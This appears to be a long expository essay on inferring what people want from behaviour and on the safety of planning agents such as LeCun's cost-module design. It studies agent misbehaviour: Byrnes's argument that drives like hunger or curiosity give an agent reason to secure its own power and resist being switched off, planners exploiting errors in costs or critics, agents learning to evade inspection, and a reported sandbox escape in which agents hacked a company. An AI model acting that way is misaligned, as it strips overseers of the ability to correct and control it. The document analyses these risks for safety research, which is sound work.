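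To plan with rollouts, a model also has to predict a person's second action from its own prediction of the first. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) tested the model Centaur on this with two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. People switch machines a few turns after such a swap. When Centaur had to continue from its own earlier choices, it switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. A model that just repeats the last choice fails in the same way, even though it predicts nearly every turn correctly when given a real person's history.

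Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations on another slot-machine task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8). On the same kind of task, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. Simulations with the same average score can therefore differ in the behaviour that a planner needs to predict. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) still used Centaur to simulate 25 participants for each experiment, and reports that theories developed from such data can generalise to humans.

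*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This limitation doesn't matter for a robot that only needs to predict which way someone will step. But even if Centaur perfectly predicted a person's habits, slips and polite answers, it would not identify which of her choices gave her what she wanted.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Inverse planning starts from a model of how people pursue goals and works backwards from their actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, do this with Bayes' rule:

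P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the actions. Suppose a guest is equally likely to want tea or water, and she takes a step toward the kettle. She would take that step with probability 0.8 if she wanted tea and 0.3 if she wanted water, perhaps because the tap is in nearly the same direction. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for tea and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for water, so the probability of tea rises to 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. A second such step raises it to 88%. But if this guest chooses water nine times out of ten, the first step raises the probability of tea only from 10% to 23%.

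The figures 0.8 and 0.3 come from assuming that the guest usually, but not always, takes an efficient route. Baker and colleagues give each action a probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is the expected value of the action for reaching the goal. If β is 0, the guest moves at random and the robot can't infer her goal from her steps. If β is large, she almost never wastes a step. The robot's conclusion therefore depends on the β it assumes. Doubling β in this example would change 0.8 to 0.94 and 0.3 to 0.16, and the same first step would then raise the probability of tea to 86%.

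Inferring a person's goal also helps to predict their actions in new situations. If someone moves the kettle, a model that has learned only where guests walk will predict the old route, but a model that has inferred that a guest wants tea can plan a route to the kettle's new position.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched 99 short animations of an "alien" moving through a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave a shortcut to one of the goals. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated that goal less likely, as the model predicts.

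The best version of the model, which allows the alien's goal to change, had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' ratings. But a simple rule, that the goal is whatever the alien last moved toward, scored 0.96. In a second experiment, participants saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The gap was wider there, with correlations of 0.95 for the model, 0.91 for the simple rule and 0.57 for a version of the model in which the goal never changes. These scores measure agreement with human observers, who can misread a person's goal.

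Language models trained on human choices can infer some things about others, but this ability may depend on the others being human. In one test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur, one such model, predict another player's moves in four economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when it was an artificial agent with matched statistics. People had shown a similar difference.

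### From goals to reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this approach from a short list of goals to a full reward function, which specifies how much a person values each outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that learning a reward function is more useful than imitating people when a machine has to do better than they do or work in a new environment.

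Suppose a guest can have water now or wait for tea. She chooses tea 70% of the time when the kettle needs five minutes and 45% of the time when it needs ten. Let v be how much more she values tea than water, and w the cost of each minute of waiting. If her choices follow the rule above with β = 1, the difference in value equals the logarithm of the odds:

v − 5w = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

v − 10w = ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20

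The solution is v = 1.90 and w = 0.21, so tea is worth about nine minutes of waiting to her. A wrong β would not change the nine-minute estimate, because it would multiply v and w by the same factor.

Other wrong assumptions are more harmful. If the guest thinks the kettle takes half as long as it does, she is weighing tea against waits of two and a half and five minutes. Tea is then worth only about four and a half minutes of waiting to her, and a robot that relies on the first estimate could make her wait twice as long as she would want.

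In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that the standard model of noisy choice tolerates a wrong β, but that standard methods don't tolerate a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future or which transition probabilities they plan with. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that even a very mild error in the model of human choice can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Collecting more choices only makes the robot more confident in the wrong reward and doesn't correct the error.

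### Why behaviour can't settle what people want

An obvious solution is to infer people's mistakes and their preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a decision procedure p, which turns wants into actions. All their skills, habits and mistakes belong to p.
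2. A machine observes only the behaviour. In the best case, it has learned to predict what the person will do in every situation.
3. Every combination of R and p that produces this behaviour fits the observations equally well.
4. Each combination has an opposite that also fits. Replace R with −R, and replace p with a procedure that does whatever p would do if the rewards had the opposite sign. The two reversals cancel out.
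5. Observing behaviour therefore can't show whether the person wants R or its opposite.

Someone who wants tea and chooses well behaves exactly like someone who hates tea and always chooses what they want least. The table shows four explanations of why a guest walks to the kettle, each requiring different help.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Sensibly | Bringing tea |
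| Anything except tea | By picking what she wants least | Bringing water |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing |
| To take each of these steps for its own sake | One step at a time | Keeping out of her way |

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that it doesn't help here. The opposite explanation is longer only by the instructions for two reversals. The habit explanation is probably shorter than the sensible one, because it merely lists the behaviour, while the sensible one also has to specify which actions were mistakes. (These lengths depend on the programming language, so this part of the argument requires a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely.)

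One reply is to add assumptions about human error, which Armstrong and Mindermann agree is necessary. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues had earlier specified in advance what particular biases look like, such as giving too much weight to the present, and then inferred preferences and biases together.

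A guest who always takes tea might like the taste or just want something hot, and offering her hot water would help to settle which. But more varied evidence like this doesn't rule out the opposite explanation, which fits her response to the hot water too. Her smile when she gets the tea is useful evidence only if the robot assumes that smiles usually express pleasure.

The robot could also ask the guest what she wants. But her answer is another action, and a guest who always does the opposite of what she wants would say "tea" when she wants water. The robot can learn from answers once it assumes that people usually answer sincerely.

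The theorem shows only that some assumption is necessary, and few people would object to assuming that guests don't systematically defeat their own aims. The practical difficulty is with cases where sensible observers disagree. Suppose a guest who has sworn off caffeine pours herself a third cup of tea. A helpful robot would offer her something else if the cup is a lapse, but fetch the milk if the vow was a passing mood. Her behaviour fits both explanations, and asking her may not settle the matter, since she might answer differently in the morning and in the evening.

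### Assistance games

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ is the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. The machine scores well only by achieving that goal, so it benefits from finding out what the goal is and has a reason to ask before it acts.

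Suppose bringing the wrong drink has a penalty of 10 and asking a question has a penalty of 1. After the guest's first step toward the kettle, the probability that she wants water is 27%, so bringing tea has an expected penalty of 2.7 and the robot should ask. It would never ask if it treated its best guess as certain. If it waits instead of asking and she takes two more steps toward the kettle, the probability that she wants water falls to 5%. Bringing tea then has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is less than the penalty for annoying her with a question.

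Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct block change earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement-learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training most of its changes were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One network predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's move. Its world model includes a person whose next action is uncertain, so unlike MuZero, AssistanceZero has to allow for several possible next states.

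The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with, and the researchers compared eight. Two assumed that people build almost optimally. After five minutes they had finished 96% and 97% of a house, while real people had finished 42%. Three others only imitated recordings of people. They predicted individual actions much better, but the best of them had finished just 18% of the house, probably because small errors accumulated. The simulated person the researchers chose combined imitation with planning and finished 44%. The researchers created it from recordings of only 18 building sessions by five people.

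With that simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and saved its partner about 65 of 245 actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player removed one wrong block, the assistant often removed the others like it.

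This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of a person's goal, but weaker evidence that it can learn what people want, because the researchers assigned the goals. Each training house came with a blueprint, so the network that predicted the goal had correct labels, which recordings of ordinary life lack. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to the game, since the simulated person is based on an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task succeeded. The results would depend on how closely the simulated user resembles real ones, and Centaur's failures in simulation suggest that this resemblance needs testing.

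### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an obstacle that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. He imagines a person whose model of the world is a causal network. Most of its variables are things the person infers rather than observes directly, such as whether a friend is happy. The person's preferences are about those variables. A machine built to help the person has its own model, with different variables, and has to find out which of them, if any, match the person's.

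Sometimes what a person wants corresponds to no variable in an accurate world model. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. Similarly, a guest might want a robot to bring her a tea that restores the balance of energies in her body. An accurate model of the body has variables for temperature, hydration and caffeine, but none for the balance of energies. The robot could bring the tea she believes will work, bring whatever would make her feel better, or try to make her believe that her energies are in balance. Her preference doesn't determine which of these the robot should do, because it is defined only within her own model.

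Even when a match exists, behaviour may not reveal it. The guest wants her friend to be happy, not just to seem happy, but she can act only on her own estimate of how the friend feels. She may also care about outcomes her choices never affect, such as the welfare of strangers she will never meet, and her choices reveal nothing about those preferences.

Wentworth thinks the problem is solvable for at least some concepts. Trees, for example, share so many features that examining one helps to predict others, so the concept would probably be useful even to a machine with a very different model. A reviewer of the essay proposes treating people as learners whose preferences refer to a rough outline of the world. Many detailed models could fit the same outline, including models more accurate than the person's own. This might work for a preference such as "my friend is happy", but it is less clear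 what it would do for the balance of energies.

In a hand-built causal network, a variable can have a familiar name but a definition that doesn't match what people mean by it. Suppose an engineer adds a variable called "comfortable" and defines it as "has not complained for ten minutes". The network would then predict complaints rather than comfort, and a shy guest who is too cold would count as comfortable. At least an inspector can read the definition, show it to guests and correct it.

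The numbers in a JEPA embedding don't come with definitions. Engineers could train a probe to detect comfort, using recordings that guests had labelled, but it would learn only which scenes guests call comfortable. If the engineers later retrained the encoder, the numbers would change meaning and the probe might stop working. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* raises the same worry about the world model in LeCun's design: "How do we reliably point to anything in it?" Another commenter notes that LeCun's paper doesn't discuss learning human preferences and instead has people specify the basic drives directly.

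Some researchers are already trying to predict people's inner states with embeddings. MIT Media Lab's *Interaction World Models* describes Social-JEPA, a model meant to help a crisis-support agent choose what to say next. It predicts how a caller's trust, resistance and arousal will change over several turns, without generating any text. Its forecasts were 2.8 to 3.9 times as accurate as those of models that reconstruct or generate the conversation. The researchers could calculate this because they built a test in which the true hidden states are known. A real caller's hidden states are not known, so engineers would have to check a prediction of trust against what the caller says and does.

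## Planning with a world model and a cost function

A robot can act on even a rough account of what people want if engineers write it as a cost function for its planner. Most planners of this kind use *model-predictive control* (MPC), which repeats six steps:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Propose many sequences of actions, each covering the next H steps (the horizon).
3. Roll out each sequence with the world model.
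4. Score each rollout, usually by adding up the costs of its predicted states.
5. Carry out the first action of the sequence with the lowest total.
6. Return to step 1 with a new observation.

The goal-image planners described earlier follow this loop, with a cost that depends only on the final state.

If a tea robot plans ten times a second with a horizon of 20 steps, it looks two seconds ahead and discards 19 of every 20 actions it plans. This is worthwhile because the robot can use each new observation to correct errors in the last plan. If a wheel slips and the robot ends up five centimetres too far to the left, the next plan starts from there.

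The basic method ignores everything after the horizon. A robot that plans two seconds ahead may put a cup on the edge of a table if the cup won't fall until ten seconds later. The method also fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so the planner can't evaluate a plan to approach slowly and choose a side once the person has stepped. It may keep waiting when a slow approach would be better.

### LeCun's cost module

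The best-known proposal for making AI safe through planning comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His planner follows the MPC loop, and the cost of each predicted state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which measures how bad the state is right now. It is a weighted sum, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, of terms that engineers write in advance. LeCun's suggestions include "pain" when something presses too hard on the robot, "hunger" when its battery runs low, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and discomfort at people's pain. He wants these terms to be immutable, so that neither training nor outside interference can make the system drift towards bad behaviour.

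TC is the *trainable critic*, which forecasts the intrinsic cost that will follow later. The agent stores each state together with its time and intrinsic cost. In training, the critic receives an old state s_τ and learns to predict the cost recorded δ steps afterwards, by minimising

‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖²

Suppose 30% of the cups left on a table's edge later fall, at a cost of 100 each. A critic trained with squared error learns to predict the average cost, so it gives such a state a cost of 30, and even a planner that looks only two seconds ahead then avoids the edge. However, the stored states used for training can include ones the world model imagined, so the world model's errors may also make the critic's predictions wrong.

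Another module, the configurator, sets the weights of the cost terms for each task. LeCun warns that if the configurator could change the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, the agent's basic drives would become hard to control, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals.

Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that this approach differs from reinforcement learning because the agent knows its cost function and can estimate the cost of an action without taking it. In slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun recommends reinforcement learning only for correcting the world model or the critic after a plan's outcome differs from the prediction.

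The 2022 paper mentions guardrails only in passing, but they are central to the 2026 slides. In the slides, the task cost applies to the final predicted state, and guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. A robot arm that hit a person on its way to the table would thus get a bad score even if the cup ended up in the right place. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes some of LeCun's examples of guardrails, including subservience to humans, empathy and "Don't run people over".

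It matters whether a guardrail is a cost or a constraint. Suppose passing within half a metre of a person adds 20 to the total, and failing to deliver the tea adds 30. If the only route passes close to someone, the planner takes it, because 20 is less than 30. A constraint removes this trade-off:

minimise the task cost, subject to g_i(s_t) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every step t

Here g_i is positive whenever a predicted state breaks guardrail i. These constraints rule out the close pass no matter how much tea is involved, but the robot needs a safe fallback, such as stopping, when no plan meets them. LeCun's 2022 formula adds up weighted costs, while his more recent statements describe constraints that the system must obey.

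The planner also needs a way to select which predicted futures to check. LeCun's design can predict several, and in adversarial settings it searches for the ones with the highest cost. He recommends replacing probabilistic models with *energy-based* ones, which score how well a future fits the past without giving it a probability. Dawid and LeCun argue that probability distributions over data such as video may be too complex to represent. With an energy-based model, an engineer could require that no plausible future contains a scald, but would have to convert the scores into probabilities to limit the chance of a scald to 0.1%.

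Planning is slow and handles one task at a time, so LeCun adds a faster mode in which a policy imitates the planner's past choices. In this mode, the agent chooses actions without using the world model or the cost module. If a child runs out from behind the sofa and the robot reacts in the fast mode, it acts without checking any guardrail, and the robot's safety depends on how well the policy learned to imitate safe plans.

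### The claim that the design is controllable

In a lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun presented the approach as a path to systems that can learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". In early 2026 he went further, claiming that these systems would "by construction" have to fulfil their goals and respect the guardrails. He was replying to Yoshua Bengio, who favours AI systems that make predictions and have no goals, and the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the reply. LeCun agrees with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he thinks this is because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text.

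An operator can change the planner's choices immediately by changing the cost function, without retraining anything, whereas fine-tuning a language model only makes bad outputs less likely. But this design guarantees only that the predicted outcome satisfies the guardrails as written, so a plan can still hurt someone if the prediction is wrong or the guardrails don't cover the harm.

LeCun remains confident. At an event in Seoul in October 2026 (reported in Korean in Park Ji-eun's *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, 2026), he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards. He also expects gradual progress, with no sudden appearance of an AI that could dominate humanity. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that even when AI systems are better than people at solving scientific problems,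 "we will still be their boss".

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped human control, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, the agents broke into another company while following their instructions, so a design that guarantees obedience to an objective, as his is meant to, would not have prevented the break-in unless someone had thought to write a guardrail against it.

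### Byrnes's objection

The most detailed criticism of the cost module comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent pursues whatever its intrinsic cost measures, so its safety depends on that cost.
2. Nobody has written an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a capable agent to be controllable or to care about people. LeCun's paper offers a few phrases on the subject and no pseudocode.
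3. Some of the drives LeCun does propose work against human control.
4. The obvious way to build kinder drives would produce a cost that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations.
5. The critic may also misjudge unfamiliar plans, because it learned from past experience.
6. The planner looks for plans with low scores, so it will tend to find the plans that the cost or the critic misjudges.

LeCun accepts the first premise, writing that the design of the intrinsic cost determines the nature of the agent's behaviour.

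The third premise rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If the cost function penalizes low battery charge, and the agent predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by securing its own power supply. A curious agent has a similar reason to resist people who might keep it from new experiences. Byrnes doesn't think engineers can solve the problem by removing these drives, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

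For the fourth premise, Byrnes has to guess how LeCun would build a drive such as empathy. In his version, people watch the robot's video and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain weighted negatively, and engineers then freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost. The highest score could go to a scene of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the AI for keeping the drug flowing, or to a film that the agent had edited until some odd visual texture raised the score. Byrnes offers these as examples of a very large class of errors, not as forecasts.

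One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal states, not raw video, and LeCun's paper supports this reading. Byrnes replied that this might make the cost generalise better, but that people would then have to label states they can't interpret. He also pointed out that the meaning of these states changes as the world model keeps learning, while the cost computed from them must never change. A guardrail could then stop working, like the comfort probe described earlier. Freezing the encoder would prevent this, but the robot then couldn't learn to recognise new kinds of hazard.

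### Leventov's reply

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) suggests changes to H-JEPA (LeCun's name for a JEPA that predicts at several levels of detail). The main addition is an "Altruism Controller", which records how much of each plan's score usually comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones such as power or resources. The normal balance depends on the type of plan. Saving energy may dominate the choice of how to move an arm, while the plan for a whole day should mostly depend on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If concern for people usually accounts for 80% of the difference between day plans, but a fuller battery accounts for 90% of the advantage of today's top-scoring plan, the controller would interrupt and make the agent plan again.

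Leventov also proposes adding parts to the critic to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes replies that he has no idea what code would match this description, even if only one person's opinion of sound reasoning counted.

To address the problem of changing internal states, Leventov suggested in the comments on Byrnes's post that the upper levels of the world model should change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all within any five-year period, so that the cost functions and people's understanding could keep up. That would be a major restriction in a field where new models appear every few months.

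Leventov concedes that the Altruism Controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, but argues that no other practical approach to AI safety comes with a proof either. He thinks LeCun's design could work, but only after an enormous amount of new science. His position is closer to Byrnes's than the title of his reply suggests.

### Can people inspect the agent's motives?

An earlier argument for the design applies even if the cost function is wrong at first. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that an agent that plans explicitly has a clear reason for each action, namely that its model predicted the action would lead to a low-cost state. If people can interpret the predicted states, they can look for catastrophic ones before the agent acts.

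The cost module's structure helps too, because an inspector can see which terms decided the choice. Suppose two plans get these scores:

| | Late tea | Close to a person | Critic's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass behind the chair | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Go around the table | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The inspector can see that the robot accepted passing somewhat close to a person, and that it would have gone around the table if the critic had forecast a cost of 1 for both routes. But the costs don't show why the critic forecast a 6 for the route around the table. The critic is a neural network, and its forecast may reflect a real hazard or a coincidence in the training data.

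The post adds that the argument works only if each module performs only its own function. If engineers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator may itself start to steer the agent's choices, and the cost terms would no longer explain them. A capable enough agent might also learn to predict the inspection and evade it. One commenter thought such a system would still be extraordinarily hard to interpret, though other designs would be even harder.

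### Where the disagreement lies

The dispute depends mostly on the premises that nobody has written a cost function that makes the agent safe, and that a planner will find the errors in any approximation of one. It doesn't depend on the premise about hunger and curiosity, though that premise gets a lot of attention. If LeCun dropped every drive that resembles self-preservation, he would still need a safe cost function.

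How serious these problems are depends on the system. For a tea robot or a factory arm, engineers can measure many of the relevant quantities, such as distance, speed and force, so they can write "don't swing your arm near people" as a formula. A robot that plans two seconds ahead also can't scheme about its power supply. Byrnes is concerned with agents that could do scientific research at a human level. Limits on measured distances won't constrain such an agent much. Guardrails such as subservience and empathy might, but nobody knows how to write them. LeCun's confidence is reasonable for the robots, but he extends it to human-level agents without showing how to specify those guardrails.

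LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about whether engineers can fix the guardrails as they go. LeCun's comparison with jets assumes that engineers can learn from failures while they are still small. Byrnes doubts that patching would work even with a minimal test case to study, because a planner could find too many unfamiliar situations. He also worries that researchers might learn how to build powerful agents before they learn how to make them safe.

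### The optimiser's curse

Engineers can now study *model exploitation*, a planner's tendency to pick actions whose outcomes the model wrongly predicts to be good. It can arise without intelligence or bad intent, through a simple statistical effect that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, all with a true cost of 10. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which will on average be about 7.5. The winner is thus overrated by 2.5, although the model has no bias at all. The planner has simply selected the plan with the luckiest error, and the more plans it compares, the luckier the winner's error will be:

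| Plans compared | Average estimate for the winner | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 10 |

In practice, plans differ in their true cost, so searching helps. If the true costs also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans has an average estimated cost of 6.5 and an average true cost of 8.2. With 10,000 plans, the estimate falls to 4.6 and the true cost to 7.3. The larger search finds a better plan, but the gap between estimated and true cost grows from 1.8 to 2.7.

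Searching harder can also make the outcome itself worse if the model predicts very low costs for a few bad plans. Suppose 999 plans in 1,000 have a cost of 5, which the model predicts correctly. The remaining plan has a true cost of 50, but the model predicts 0, perhaps because the plan involves a movement missing from the recordings.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a bad plan | Average true cost |
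|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50 |

The model's average error over all plans is only 0.05, so it would do very well on an ordinary test. A planner that uses gradients, as LeCun prefers, repeatedly adjusts a plan in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost. This can lead it to the bad plan, where the model is wrong, without relying on chance. Researchers use the same method to construct images that fool image classifiers.

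Hard constraints don't prevent this. Suppose a guardrail requires a clearance of half a metre, and the planner considers 100 shortcuts that would actually pass 30 centimetres from a person. If the predicted clearance has a standard error of 10 centimetres, each shortcut has a 2.3% chance of appearing to satisfy the guardrail. If the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 does, and since shortcuts save time, the planner will probably choose it. Similar plans usually have similar errors, which lowers this figure, but a guardrail that rejects a randomly chosen shortcut 97.7% of the time is still much less reliable for the one the planner picks.

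Two results described earlier fit this pattern. More search made MuZero play worse when it couldn't see its opponent's moves, and the failures in *Search or Scoring?* came from bad scores rather than too little search.

### Remedies and what they cost

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to give less weight to less reliable estimates. Suppose plans cost 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A familiar plan has a predicted cost of 8 with a standard error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted cost of 7 with a standard error of 2. Bayes' rule moves the familiar plan's prediction 20% of the way back to 10 and the unfamiliar plan's 80% of the way, because those are the shares of the variance due to error. The corrected costs are 8.4 and 9.4, so the familiar plan is the better choice.

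A world model doesn't come with reliable standard errors, so engineers often estimate them with an ensemble. The planner then minimises

average predicted cost + λ × disagreement

where λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose five networks predict costs of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 12 for a shortcut, and all five predict 4 for the usual route. The shortcut has the lower average, 3, but its standard deviation is 4.6. With λ = 1, its score is 7.6 and the robot takes the usual route. If the shortcut's true cost is 12, the penalty has saved the robot 8. If it is 1, the penalty has cost 3. With λ = 0.1, the robot takes the shortcut either way.

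The best-known method of this type is MOPO, which Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020. Wang and colleagues use it as their representative defence against errors in a model's predictions. MOPO trains a policy inside a world model learned from a fixed set of recordings, and replaces the predicted reward r with

r − λ × u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s. If u is never too small and λ is large enough, the policy's real performance is at least as good as its penalised score. This turns an overestimate into a safe underestimate, but the guarantee depends on an error estimate that nobody can fully check. In practice, MOPO uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. That spread includes ordinary randomness, so the method also penalises risks that the model understands well.

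MOPO outperformed both earlier model-based methods and the best methods without a world model on the standard benchmarks of the time. It also did well on two tasks that required behaviour different from that in the recordings. These tests used simulated robots, so a wrong λ only wasted computing time. An engineer choosing λ for a real robot handling hot tea can't find the best value by trial and error. The penalty also fails when all the networks make the same mistake.

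A stricter remedy is to allow only plans that resemble the recordings. The clearest recent evidence comes from Detkov and Thomson's 2026 comparison in scanned homes, described earlier, where this restriction prevented most failures but also ruled out some shorter routes. Byrnes considers the idea promising but undeveloped, and thinks the drawbacks would be much greater in a research system because the most obvious ways to keep an agent near its data would severely limit its ability to learn and invent.

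In his interview with Manyika, LeCun says that an agent should predict how reliable its predictions are, and that when it is uncertain what an action will do, it should take the action and learn from the result. A curious agent therefore gets a reward for the same disagreement that MOPO penalizes. Either approach can be right, depending on the situation. A robot should explore when it is handling cold water in an empty room, but not when it is handling hot tea around guests. In LeCun's design, the configurator would have to determine which situation the agent is in, but he describes that module in the least detail.

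Engineers can also shorten the rollouts. Michael Janner and colleagues showed in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) that a policy can learn well from imagined rollouts of only a few steps if each one starts from a real recorded state. Fewer errors then accumulate, and the planner has fewer ways to exploit them. But the agent doesn't foresee harms that occur after the rollout ends, such as the cup that falls ten seconds later, unless a critic predicts them, and the planner can exploit the critic's errors too. The *Skill-JEPA* maze tests described earlier suggest that short horizons also make distant goals hard to reach.

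These remedies all address prediction errors, so they don't help when the predictions are right but the cost function is wrong. In Hu's 2026 experiment with the simulated cup, for example, planners often failed even with the true physics. Checking for disagreement within an ensemble would not have revealed those failures, because perfect predictors would all have made the same predictions.

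## Checking proposed actions against predicted outcomes

Engineers can also use a world model to check actions proposed by a planner, a policy or a human operator. A *safety filter* predicts the outcome of each proposed action, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with a safer one. The model's errors have fewer chances to cause harm when it checks one proposal than when it compares 10,000 plans, but this advantage disappears if the proposer can keep submitting variations until one passes.

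### Leaving a safe way out

A filter that checks only the next state can approve an action that makes a later accident unavoidable. Suppose a tea robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards a seated person and can't steer. If its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs half a metre to stop. At 0.45 metres from the person, a collision is already certain, even though it won't have happened a tenth of a second later.

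*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, finds these doomed states. It uses a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in failures, and a model f(s, a) of the next state. The safety value of a state is

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}

V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always takes the safest action. If ℓ is the distance to the person in metres, then at 0.45 metres ℓ is 0.45, but V is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. A negative V means no action can prevent the failure.

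The filter predicts the state that a proposed action leads to and computes V there. If V is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the robot takes the action with the highest V, which here is to brake. The same calculation therefore detects unsafe actions and selects the replacement. Like a hard constraint, the minimum allows no trade-offs. But the result depends on the accuracy of the model f. For example, half a metre is too short if the person stands up and walks towards the robot.

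An earlier approach built safety into the policy itself. *SafeDreamer* (2023) gave Dreamer a second critic that forecasts safety costs, and trained the policy in imagination to earn reward while keeping those costs down. A Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts, sets how heavily the costs count. The agent still had accidents while collecting real experience during training, so the method suits simulators better than physical settings such as kitchens. It also makes only one agent safer, whereas a filter can guard any policy.

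### Reachability in a learned model

Engineers can solve the equation for V on a grid when the state has three or four variables, but not when it is an embedding of several hundred numbers. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) approximated V with reinforcement learning inside a world model. People labelled recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learned ℓ from the labels. Training V then needed only imagined rollouts.

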